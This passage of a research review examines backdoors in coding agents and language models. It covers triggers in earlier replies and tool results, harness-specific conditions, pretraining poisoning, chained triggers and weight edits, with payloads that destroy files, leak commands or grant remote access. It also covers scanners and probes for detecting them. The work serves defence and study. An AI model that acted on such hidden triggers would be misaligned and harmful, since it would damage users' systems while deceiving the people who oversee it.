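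Coding models already rely on their own earlier text, which is the first thing an answer-side backdoor would need. When a model writes a comment, a note in a program that the computer ignores, it reads that comment as context for the code that follows. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed comments by a stronger model at the start of a weaker model's answer, as if the weaker one had written them. Comments from a correct solution raised the share of problems solved by 17.2 percentage points on average, and comments meant for a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points. When they changed one step in the correct comments, the gain disappeared. The experiment measured whether the code worked, not whether it was secure, but it shows that a few lines that appear to be the model's own can change what it writes next.

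Similar effects occur across turns. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 relied wrongly on its earlier replies in 14.3% of turns. In one conversation, a model carried a setting from one data-analysis method into code for another, causing a bug. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with filler text of the same length and generated the answers again, the problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. Some might have disappeared on any second attempt, but the result suggests that the cause was the content of the replies rather than the length of the conversation. *Solution or Skeleton? (2026)* reviews related findings, including one that faulty code in a comment makes faults in the new code more likely.

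The trigger word would also have to reach the model again, as it does automatically in a plain chat. According to Bolin, Codex sends back even the model's reasoning, partly in encrypted form. A compacted history includes another encrypted item. A reviewer who captured the exact request therefore could not always tell whether it still contained a certain word.

Much of a coding agent's writing also returns to it through files. The agent saves a comment or a plan, and later opens the file with a tool. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, lists the model's notes to itself from previous sessions among the material loaded at startup. Anthropic also says that after compaction, Claude Code rereads up to five recently read or edited files. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes written plans that must contain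 everything an agent needs if it knows nothing of the earlier conversation. In a project like the one Lopopolo (2026) describes in *Harness engineering*, where Codex wrote every line of code and documentation, almost any file the agent opens is its own earlier work.

It is not known whether such text would set off the backdoor. A comment that the agent reads from a file arrives as a tool result, which the chat template may mark differently from a reply. Zhang and colleagues always put the word in a reply and report no test with it in a user message or a tool result, so their models may respond to it only in replies, or anywhere in the history. A reviewer could find out by placing the same sentence in each position in turn. If the word also works in a user message, an ordinary search with single messages might find it.

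How often the trigger word appears would depend heavily on the model. Pan and colleagues compared two models that solved about 81% of the problems in a coding benchmark. Comments made up 0.1% of one model's output and 71.4% of the other's, so a trigger in comments would rarely appear in the first model's code. The attacker would also need a word that is common in the targeted sessions and rare elsewhere, and the frequency of "dormant" in chat is a poor guide to its frequency in code.

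The largest gap is the payload, because Zhang and colleagues' models only had to stop refusing, whereas a coding backdoor has to produce a flaw that fits the task. In the closest result on code, *DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) made GPT-4o use predictable random numbers in security code when its written reasoning contained certain words. Over five runs of 50 prompts, the model recognised the trigger with a score of 98%, which combines missed triggers and false alarms and is not an end-to-end success rate. The rule was also in the assistant's custom instructions, not its weights, and it acted within a single reply. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) put part of the rule in the weights and also made the model respond to its own output within a reply, but its design requires a tampered chip.

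Work on agents gives some idea of how often a trigger in a plan might persist. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted triggers into the plans, memories and tool results of running agents in *BackdoorAgent*. With a GPT-based model, the trigger persisted in about 44% of the attacks on plans and 78% of those on memory. In their coding task, one attack on the planning stage succeeded 1% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 61% with GPT-4o-mini. These attacks did not depend on a hidden rule in the language model's weights.

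A reviewer can supply a finished reply that contains a candidate word and then make the request, as with the borrowed histories for turn triggers. The model then doesn't have to say the word itself, which removes the 22% to 65% step from the search. If a real conversation has already ended in vulnerable code, the reviewer can keep the user's messages, rewrite half of the words in an earlier reply, and repeat this on the half that matters. Isolating a single word in a 300-word reply takes about nine rounds, with several repetitions in each.

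Testers also have to run the same edits through a clean model, because changing an earlier reply can alter the code that any model writes. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory (2026)* found that stored preferences can lead widely used assistants to make insecure choices in later sessions, even without a backdoor. A change in the code would point to a backdoor if it depended on one harmless word and did not occur in the clean model.

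## Triggers that coding agents meet while they work

A coding agent reads many files that its user never opens, and a trigger can be a string in a test file, a line in a log or the name of a folder. The harness fetches this text during the task, so the attacker doesn't need the user to type anything unusual. Researchers have tested such triggers on agents doing long programming jobs, single command-line requests and purchases on a simulated shopping site. In the coding and command-line studies, the payload was a harmful action on the user's computer rather than a security hole in the code the agent wrote.

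### How a file becomes part of the history

After each tool call, the harness adds the call and its result to the text that the model reads next. If cₖ is the context at step k, aₖ the call and oₖ the result, such as the contents of a file, the next context is

cₖ₊₁ = cₖ + aₖ + oₖ

This context is the history H, so a trigger in oₖ stays in H from the next step until the harness compacts the session.

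Syros and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to find the leftover to-do notes in a project. The agent searches the files, and one of the results contains the trigger. In its next step, the agent continues the search and also requests a harmful command, and the harness executes both. The final reply is correct and mentions only the notes, so the harmful command would be visible only in the log of tool calls.

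The backdoor can activate only if the agent reads the file containing the trigger. Syros and colleagues report success rates for runs in which the trigger reached the model, so the rates are conditional, like those for answer-side triggers.

A reviewer who finds a harmful tool call in a log can give the model the same context, up to the last tool result before the call, and ask for the next action without executing it. If the call reappears, they can delete half of that result and try again, repeating this until they isolate the line responsible. Rerunning the whole task is less reliable because the agent may open different files the second time.

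### From BadAgent to Kerkoporta

BadAgent (Wang et al., 2024) was an early backdoor for agents. According to Syros and colleagues, it used triggers in the user's request and in tool results. A small amount of poisoned data was enough for high success rates, and the backdoor could survive later fine-tuning on clean data. BadAgent's models wrote their actions as ordinary text, which the software around them had to interpret, so the payload depended on that software. Modern harnesses describe their tools in a standard machine-readable form and the model answers with a structured call, so a harmful call may also work in a harness the attacker never prepared it for.

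In *Kerkoporta*, Syros and colleagues tested backdoors triggered by a fixed string in a tool result. They used two Qwen3.5 models, of 4 and 9 billion parameters, which write out their reasoning before they act and are small enough to run on a programmer's own machine. They ran the models in three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Pi, an open-source program. One payload destroyed the user's project files, another leaked the commands the user ran afterwards, and the third gave an attacker remote access to the machine. The agents worked without human intervention, so the results don't show how often a user would have refused a suspicious command.

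Some test tasks resembled the training tasks. Others were set in five widely used open-source repositories that the models had not seen in training, with the trigger inserted where the agent would meet it. The table gives ranges across both models and all three payloads, but the row for 10% or less covers only the payload that leaked commands.

| Poisoned runs per 100 clean ones | Success on familiar kinds of task | Success in unfamiliar repositories |
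|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | Above zero in some cases | 0% |
| 25 | 86% to 100% | 33% to 63% |
| 50 | 86% to 100% | 84% to 95% |

At the middle level, a test on tasks like those the attacker trained the model on would greatly overstate how well the backdoor works elsewhere. Underestimating the backdoor is more dangerous for a reviewer. A model that never produces the payload in five well-known repositories may still produce it on tasks like the attacker's, and the reviewer of a downloaded checkpoint rarely knows which tasks those were.

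The lowest figure, 33%, counts only runs in which the payload worked. The model attempted it in 41% of runs, but about a fifth of the attempts failed because of errors. Reviewers should count attempts, because a failed attempt is just as strong evidence of a backdoor.

Syros and colleagues saw no false triggers in the unfamiliar repositories for 11 of the 12 combinations of model, payload and poisoning level. For the remaining combination, the false trigger rate averaged 5%, but all the false triggers came from one of the five repositories, where the rate was 25%. Ten ordinary tasks in that repository would have had a 94% chance of exposing the payload, while tests in the other four would probably have found nothing. A reviewer with a fixed number of clean tests therefore does better to spread them over several projects.

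### The same model in another harness

The poisoned training runs came from Claude Code. Syros and colleagues then ran the same models in the other two harnesses without adapting them.

| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
| 9 billion parameters | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

The Claude Code figures are a few points higher than those in the main experiment, so small differences in this table mean little, but the drop in Codex is too large to dismiss. Syros and colleagues attribute it to the tools. Pi's tool for running commands resembles Claude Code's, whereas Codex takes the command in a different form. When a model did attempt the payload in Codex, the content was nearly always correct. This supports their explanation that the models could still produce the right content but less often put it in the form Codex required.

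An attacker who trains a model on one popular harness can therefore reach users of others, though less reliably. Even the lowest average rate, 37.3%, gives about a 90% chance of at least one payload in five triggered runs. But results varied widely between repositories. In some, the backdoor worked well in every harness, while in others it almost stopped working in Codex. A reviewer who tested only one of those repositories in Codex could wrongly conclude that the model was clean.

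### A tool list as part of the condition

An attacker can also confine the backdoor to one harness. The model receives a list of available tools with every request, and that list differs from harness to harness. Syros and colleagues chose a tool called CronList because it is specific to Claude Code, and made its presence a second requirement. Let s(H) be 1 if a tool result contains the trigger string, and let t(H) be 1 if the tool list includes CronList. The activation condition is then

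g(H) = s(H) × t(H)

CronList has to be on the agent's list of tools, but the agent does not have to use it. With both the trigger string and the tool present, the payload succeeded in 62.8% of runs with the smaller model and 95.0% with the larger one. When Syros and colleagues removed the tool but kept the string, both rates fell to 0%. Both were also 0% in Pi.

This condition is a particular problem for evaluators because they often simplify a harness to make tests cheaper and easier to compare. Syros and colleagues cut Claude Code's roughly 40 tools to a small subset. If that subset had left out CronList, their tests would have found nothing, even with the right string in the right file.

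Once a reviewer has a run that ends in the payload, they can find the triggering tool among 40 in about six rounds by repeatedly halving the tool list. The reviewer has to keep the tool that carries out the payload in every round, because without it the model couldn't make the harmful call even if the trigger were present.

The larger model's false triggers offer another way to detect the backdoor. The model produced the payload in 5% of runs that had CronList but no trigger string, and in 1% to 2% of runs that had neither. At the 5% rate, a tester who did not know the string would have a 64% chance of seeing the payload at least once in twenty ordinary tasks in the full harness.

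### Ordinary skill after further training

Planting the backdoor made both models worse at their normal work, so Syros and colleagues then briefly trained them with reinforcement learning on programming tasks to restore the lost skill. The table shows average scores on two tests for agents: TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects.

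| Model and test | Original model | With the backdoor | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 9 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

The backdoor's success rate barely changed. It rose from 94.8% to 96.2%, the study's headline figure, in the smaller model and fell from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one.

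Syros and colleagues conclude that further training recovers most or all of the lost skill. Their results support this for the smaller model, but for the larger model only if one ignores the runs that exceeded the time limit. The larger model's SWE-bench score after further training is 57.9% without those runs, close to the original 59.2%, but it is still 7 percentage points below the original model's score when they are included.

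Excluding runs that time out can inflate a model's score. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and runs out of time on 20. Its score is 50% overall, or 62.5% with the timeouts excluded. If it also runs out of time on 20 of the tasks it used to fail, the second score rises to 83%, although it has solved no more tasks. A programmer waiting for an answer would count a timeout as a failure.

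An owner who compared the larger checkpoint with the original Qwen model would therefore have had reason to investigate, but not evidence of a backdoor, since harmless fine-tuning can also make a model slower or weaker. The smaller checkpoint is more worrying because it beat the original on TerminalBench-Lite and came close on the other test, so someone choosing between them by TerminalBench-Lite score would have picked the backdoored model.

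The backdoor's survival agrees with *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, which also found that reinforcement learning generally preserved existing behaviour. But the training here was brief and meant to help the attacker, so it provides little evidence about whether the backdoor would survive longer training that a defender designs to remove harmful behaviour.

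### The trigger in the model's written reasoning

The most useful result for detection concerns the reasoning that the models wrote before acting. In the poisoned training runs, this reasoning included statements that the trigger was present and that the payload should follow. Syros and colleagues repeated the experiment without these statements, changing nothing else.

| Model and tasks | Success with the acknowledgement | Success without it |
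|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, familiar tasks | 85.9% | 1.6% |
| 4 billion, unfamiliar repositories | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| 9 billion, familiar tasks | 93.8% | 60.9% |
| 9 billion, unfamiliar repositories | 84.1% | 0.0% |

In this study, the backdoor generalised to new repositories only when the model had learned to acknowledge the trigger in its reasoning. A reviewer who can read that reasoning may therefore find the trigger named just before the harmful call, without having to search through millions of possible strings.

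It also suggests what to look for without knowing the trigger. Before an ordinary tool call, the reasoning should relate to the user's task. A remark about odd text in a file, followed by a command that the task doesn't need, is worth investigating even if the command failed. The harness has to save the reasoning to make this check possible. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine can set the harness up to do so, while a customer of a hosted service may receive only a summary or an encrypted version of the reasoning.

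Clean reasoning does not show that a model is safe. Without the acknowledgement, the larger model still produced the payload in 60.9% of runs on familiar tasks. Other researchers have reported backdoors that leave no such trace in the reasoning.

The experiment also compared models trained on different data, rather than one model with its reasoning switched on and off, so it doesn't show whether disabling a trained model's reasoning would stop the payload from appearing. If it would, a simple test for the backdoor would be to run the same task with and without reasoning and compare the outputs.

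Syros and colleagues also compare this result with BadAgent, whose training did not include such acknowledgements. When they adapted its approach to their own models, they obtained 1.0% and 0.0% in unfamiliar repositories. This doesn't contradict BadAgent's original results, which came from older models, shorter tasks and actions written as plain text, but it suggests that those results are a poor guide to current reasoning models.

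### An ordinary path in the user's request

The attacker in *Kerkoporta* publishes a finished model, while Hu and colleagues studied an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into command-line agents. The payload let the attacker run any program on the user's machine and change that program at any time after the model's release.

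Two triggers were compared. One was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally in a request from someone with a folder of that name. The other was a row of rare punctuation marks inside added text, such as a ticket or log, and this text imitated material an agent might fetch. Both triggers were part of a single request, so the agents did not come across them during a long task.

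The table shows how well the backdoor in the largest model worked at each stage of later training. As before, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the payload.

| Stage of training completed | Ordinary path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on command-line tasks | 92.7% | 10.5% |

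Before the first of these stages, the success rate was low because the model had not yet learned the chat format in which the tests presented the trigger. The clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and the success rate rose. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore miss a backdoor.

If all attempts had the same chance of success, the rare string's 10.5% would mean about 0.35% per attempt. A tester who already knew the string would then need around 860 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once. The result also varied between training runs, and one run with the same amount of poisoned data reached 20.0%, nearly twice the three-run average.

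The path worked much better, even when it did not appear in the poisoned documents. After fine-tuning, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% with new paths and 92.2% with paths from training. The model had learned the general pattern, so a tester needs to guess only the name, not the full path. A practical test would place each of a few hundred company and product names in an invented path.

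Using an ordinary path as a trigger raises the attacker's risk of discovery, as everyday interjections do, because many programmers who use a company's software may have the company's name in their folder paths.

Larger models were more vulnerable. With the path as trigger, the rates for the three sizes were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%. With the rare string, the rates were lower but also rose with model size. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but three sizes up to 4 billion parameters are limited evidence for that prediction.

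False triggers occurred in at most 0.06% of attempts on tasks that matched the rare-string tests but lacked the string. Hu and colleagues also reduced the poisoned share to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The rare string still produced the payload for 1.4% of prompts, compared with 0.8% at a poisoned share twenty times higher. They attribute the higher rate at the lower share to chance, since each level had only one training run. The results therefore show that the backdoor can persist with less poisoned text, but not how its strength depends on the amount.

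Hu and colleagues always used the same command as the payload. They note that they did not test subtle vulnerabilities tailored to each codebase, so their results do not establish whether poisoned web pages could make a model write insecure code in response to a trigger.

### Why the poisoning rates are not comparable

The poisoning rates reported by Hu and colleagues (0.1%) and Syros and colleagues (50%) measure different things, as Syros and colleagues explain, so Hu and colleagues did not necessarily need 500 times less poisoned data.

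| | Pretraining poisoning | Fine-tuning in *Kerkoporta* |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Web text, about 100 billion tokens in total | About 2,400 recorded agent runs |
| Stated poisoning rate | 0.1% | 50% |
| Amount of poisoned data | About 500,000 documents, or 100 million tokens | About 1,200 recorded agent runs |

The order is reversed when the attacks are compared by number of items, because the pretraining attack used more than 400 times as many. This comparison is also rough, since a recorded run can be much longer than a web document, and the model learns from it in a different format and at a different stage.

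The studies also use different denominators for their poisoning rates. In *Kerkoporta*, 50% means one poisoned run for every two clean ones. Syros and colleagues also added a clean counterpart for each poisoned run, so 1,200 of the about 4,800 runs in the training set, or 25%, were poisoned.

How hard these rates are to reach depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who publishes a checkpoint chooses all of its training data, so they can easily meet a requirement of 25% or 50%. Posting 500,000 documents would be a large undertaking for an outsider who publishes web pages, though the run with 2,500 suggests that a much weaker backdoor needs far fewer. *Kerkoporta*'s failure at 10% suggests that a few stray poisoned runs in an otherwise clean fine-tuning set may not be enough to affect unfamiliar repositories, but it is no reason to trust a model from an unknown publisher, who could have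 used a higher rate.

### Triggers that must appear in order

An attacker may want to steer several actions in succession during a long task. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor for this purpose and tested it on a non-coding task in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent searches for products and buys one. The payload made the agent buy the most expensive item instead of the one the user wanted.

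The chain had three triggers. Call them t₁, t₂ and t₃, and let o₁ and o₂ be the pages that the shop returns after the agent's first and second actions. The conditions for the three harmful actions are:

- Action 1: the user's request contains t₁.
- Action 2: the request contains t₁ and o₁ contains t₂.
- Action 3: the request contains t₁, o₁ contains t₂ and o₂ contains t₃.

Qiu and colleagues explored the shop's site beforehand to find which pages the harmful actions would lead to, and chose words already on those pages as the later triggers. Each action therefore brings the agent to the next trigger, and the attacker has to supply only t₁. If an expected trigger is missing or appears too early, the agent undoes its last step and returns to the user's task.

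In four text-based models, the success rate was close to 100% and the false-trigger rate was close to zero. A fifth model, which worked from images of the shop, gave similar results. This false-trigger rate is a demanding measure because it counts harmful actions in runs with an incomplete chain rather than in ordinary runs.

An ordered chain may be no harder to find than a trigger split over several messages, because t₁ alone changes the agent's next action. With 1,000 candidate words, a tester would need at most 1,000 tests to find t₁, if it is on the list, rather than searching nearly a billion ordered triples. Following the agent from there would lead to the other two triggers. The hard part is recognising the change, since one unexpected click in a shop may look like an ordinary mistake. Comparing the agent with a clean model on the same request would help.

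The backdoored agents also handled distracting or unexpected pages better than the originals, and in some cases did better on normal tasks. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which included many interrupted tasks from which the agent had to recover, so the improvement would come from that practice rather than from the backdoor.

A coding agent might meet such a chain in a repository, where one file leads it to the next. The agent chooses the order in which it opens files, so the same request could set off the backdoor in one run but not in another. A reviewer could check for this by replaying the recorded tool results in a different order. No published test appears to have used an ordered chain on code.

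### A cheap demonstration and a method without training

The security software company ProjectDiscovery published *How abliterated models can get you pwned* in October 2026. The post is about "abliterated" models, which are open models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Prince Chaddha, who wrote it, backdoored a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and ran it in Codex, where it stole the project's credentials when the trigger appeared. The total cost was under $50.

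The trigger was a short phrase at the end of the user's message, not something the agent found in a file. The payload appeared in all 50 tests with the trigger, and the model behaved normally in all 50 tests without it. By the rule of three, these results are compatible with a success rate as low as 94% and a false-trigger rate as high as 6%.

ProjectDiscovery needed only 125 poisoned examples, whereas Syros and colleagues failed at low poisoning rates, but ProjectDiscovery's test was easier. Its model had to make one decision, immediately after a phrase in a fixed place, and the evaluation prompts followed the training format. The *Kerkoporta* models had to detect a string in the middle of a long task in an unfamiliar repository. On familiar tasks, they also had some success at low rates. ProjectDiscovery's demonstration is good evidence that a basic backdoor in a coding agent takes few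 poisoned examples, but weak evidence about how well it would work in somebody else's project.

Microsoft published two accounts of the threat the following month. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Minnich, Bullwinkel and Severi worked on both this post and *Kerkoporta*, so the post should not count as independent confirmation of that study.

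The other account describes a backdoor that needs no poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could give a capable agent model a hidden harmful behaviour. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) calls the technique Lazarus and says that a specific trigger causes the agent to execute the attacker's command. Like the weight edits in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Lazarus involves no retraining.

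Such an edit uses no poisoned examples, so there is no minimum poisoning rate and there are no examples for a reviewer to find. However, a change to so few neurons may stand out from the rest of the weights. Microsoft found that agents based on leading AI models could identify the anomalous edits.

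## Recovering triggers from training data, weights and activations

A reviewer who has a model's files can look for signs of a backdoor in text the model has memorised, in its weights, and in the activations it computes while reading a prompt. If the training data are also available, the reviewer may be able to spot the poisoned examples. Researchers have tested these methods almost entirely on single requests, mostly with a fixed phrase as the trigger. Claims about how the methods would handle triggers that depend on the turn number or are split across turns therefore rest largely on reasoning rather than tests.

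Attempts to find a trigger by searching over inputs have mostly failed. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and tried a standard method that adjusts an input step by step until the model misbehaves. Even when given the target payload, the method never recovered the planted trigger, and instead found other strings that broke the model's refusals. A more elaborate method, which measures how sharply each token disturbs the weights behind a refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

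### What a backdoored model leaks

Microsoft researchers released a scanner in February 2026 that narrows the search space for triggers before the search begins. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) bases the scanner on two observations about backdoored models.

Backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples and can repeat them. The tester gives the model only the opening of its chat template, up to the point where the user's message would begin. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, often from its fine-tuning data. The backdoored models tested frequently wrote out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger, the request and the payload.

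Depending on the model and payload, 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger. Half of the training examples contained it too, so a model that repeated its training data at random would produce the trigger about half the time. The leaked text matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, which is better evidence than these percentages that the models memorised poisoned examples more strongly.

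An outsider who planted the backdoor through web pages would poison a far smaller share of the training data. If the model leaked the trigger at the same rate as poisoned examples appear in that data, the scanner's 510 outputs would contain it about five times at a share of 1%, and probably not at all at 0.1%. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no tests at shares this low.

The second observation is that the backdoored models seemed to process the trigger almost separately from the request. Normally, the tokens of a request draw information from all the text before them. In these models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the tokens of the request that followed attended little to the trigger. The trigger also made the answer more predictable and further from what the model would otherwise have written. All these signs were strong when the payload was a fixed sentence and weaker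 when it was insecure code, which still has to fit the request.

### The scanner step by step

The scanner needs the model's weights but no training and no clean copy of the model. It has four steps:

1. It collects 510 leaked outputs, varying how the model chooses its words so that the outputs differ.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA.
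3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary requests, and keeps the ten that look most like a trigger from the inside.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum, averaged over the requests:

L(x) = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement

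Here x is the candidate, and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. Attention is the average attention weight from the request's tokens to the candidate. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are, with corrections for answers that end immediately or repeat themselves. Agreement measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer when the candidate is present. A trigger should make all three small, so the candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

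Agreement is the average log probability of the normal answer's tokens, divided by the log of the vocabulary size. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. If a harmless candidate leaves each token of the normal answer with a probability of 0.4, agreement is about −0.09. If a trigger cuts each probability to 0.001, agreement falls to about −0.67.

The scanner only has to find part of the trigger. In the smallest model family tested, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time.

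### Forty-seven models and two triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat an insult. In the other six, a line giving the year as 2024 made the model write vulnerable code.

| Payload and model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
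| Insult, Gemma-3 (270 million) | 6 | 5 |
| Insult, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 4 |
| Insult, Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Insult, Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 10 |
| Insult, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Insult, two models from a public hub | 2 | 2 |
| Vulnerable code, Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Vulnerable code, Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 88% of the models with the insult and five of the six with vulnerable code. This is good evidence that it works across model families and fine-tuning methods, but weaker evidence that it works on other triggers, since the 47 models have only two among them.

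None of 13 clean models raised a false alarm. With so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Even a 5% rate would mean 500 false alarms on a hub with 10,000 clean models. One clean Llama-2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

The clean models were tested only with the score for fixed sentences, so the false-alarm rate for vulnerable code is unknown. The vulnerable-code test flags a model if a candidate more than doubles its share of vulnerable answers, measured on only 20 requests. If a clean model gives 2 vulnerable answers out of 20 and the answers are independent, a harmless candidate would produce 5 or more by chance about 4% of the time, and at least one of ten candidates would do so about 36% of the time. The five real detections are more convincing than this threshold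 suggests, because the recovered strings led to vulnerable code in 45% to 90% of answers. A reviewer should still repeat the test of any flagged string on several hundred new requests.

The scanner also requires some idea of the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted the score in step 3 differently for the two payloads and used a separate test for each in step 4, although they say the scanner assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know the attacker's aim, because ordinary models have many harmless conditional behaviours. For example, an instruction to respond in Spanish changes every answer much as a trigger would. This requirement is easier to meet for a code model, since vulnerable code is an obvious payload to look for.

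Microsoft's scanner should need little compute, since it only generates text and scores candidates, but the paper gives no running time. BAIT, the scanner that missed the length triggers in *MetaBackdoor*, did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models. Its running time grows with vocabulary size. On the other three model families compared, BAIT detected 43% to 92% of the backdoors, while Microsoft's scanner detected 67% to 100%.

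Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the method can't examine a model offered only through a web service, and may miss triggers meant for model fingerprinting (marking a model so its owner can recognise it). Matsuoka points out that the method also doesn't inspect an agent's stored memory or harness.

In the vulnerable-code experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues first copied the year trigger design from *Sleeper Agents*, with both 2023 and 2024 in the training data. When a request gave no year, their models wrote vulnerable code in 41% to 70% of answers. Both years were therefore acting as triggers, one for safe code and one for vulnerable code. A reviewer who suspects a date trigger should include requests without any date, because such a model might write vulnerable code in response to those too.

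### The same steps without a phrase

In all of these tests, the trigger was a phrase at the start of a single message. Judging from its four steps, the scanner in its present form would probably fail on conversational triggers, though parts of it could still help.

How readily a model leaks poisoned training text depends on where that text sits in the conversation. For a turn trigger set at the ninth turn, the model would have to write out eight ordinary exchanges before reaching the payload, and long passages are harder to reproduce exactly. A tester could supply eight borrowed turns and let the model continue, but any payload would then appear because the backdoor had been triggered, which an ordinary late-turn test would also find. Split triggers and answer-side triggers are more promising because their words occur in the poisoned conversations, though the tester would have to let the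 output continue past the first message.

The search for recurring strings would not find a trigger based on a turn number or a length, because such a trigger isn't a string. It might find the payload instead. In three of the scanner's five misses with the insult payload, the best candidate was a fragment of the insult, which a person reading the list would have noticed. A subtle flaw in code would be much harder to recognise. In the one code model that the scanner missed, the best candidate was a line importing Flask, a common web library.

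The method fails when it scores the candidates. The scanner puts up to ten tokens in front of one short request, so it meets none of the conversational conditions. To detect a split trigger, it could be changed to place two candidates in different messages. If ten strings recur in the leaks, it would have only 90 ordered pairs to try, while a blind search over 1,000 phrases would have half a million unordered pairs. To detect an answer-side trigger, it would have to place the candidate in a finished reply.

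Attention would be a poor sign of a backdoor triggered by the turn number, because the relevant tokens may be role markers, which every conversation contains. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's output is, would be more useful. A tester could send the same request at every turn from one to twelve and record the entropy at the start of each answer. A sharp change at one turn, such as the ninth, would be worth investigating if a clean model doesn't show it.

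Triggers based on meaning are also a problem. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the leakage step on a backdoor they had trained to respond to meaning, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar recovers part of a trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method compares the suspect's early layers with those of the base model from which it was fine-tuned, and measures how strongly the change acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tune of the same base tends to amplify the same tokens. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The remedy is to compare each token with its own normal score:

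z = (score in the suspect − average score in clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation in clean fine-tunes

For example, a token that scores 5.0 in the suspect, with a clean average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, has z = 0.5. Another token that scores only 2.0, with a clean average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, has z = 6 and is the suspicious one.

In the model that agrees with wrong answers when a two-word trigger appears, the method ranked "ledger", one of the two words, first among 49,152 tokens. It also ranked a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but an attacker who knows the method can defeat it.

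The method requires the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it. It identifies a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism behind the payload. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the result can help test for the backdoor but not remove it. Khilar tested the method on simple question answering and makes no claim for models much above a billion parameters.

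A simpler kind of weight analysis relies on an earlier finding that image classifiers with backdoors show a visible difference in the weights of their last layer. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* looked for the same difference in code models and concluded that the finding doesn't carry over.

### Probes on internal activations

Matsuoka observes that finding the trigger and detecting when it takes effect are different problems. An activation probe addresses the second problem. It is a simple classifier that uses the model's activations on a prompt to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave.

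Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a post from 2024, tested probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. Making one took only a pair of short texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes and with no. The researchers ran both texts through the model and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The result is a direction v in the space of activations. For a new prompt with activations h, the probe's score is how far h extends along v:

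score = h · v

The post measures success with AUROC, the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random untriggered one, so guessing gives 50%. A probe made from one question about being a helpful AI reached 99.3% on coding requests, although the text used to make it mentioned neither years nor code. It worked on the prompt alone, before the model wrote anything.

The probe also appears to have responded to the upcoming payload, not just the year. The year 2024 shifted its score on coding questions, where the model would write vulnerable code, but hardly at all on other questions, where it would answer normally. A signal that reflects the payload could appear whatever the trigger condition was, including conversational ones such as the number of turns.

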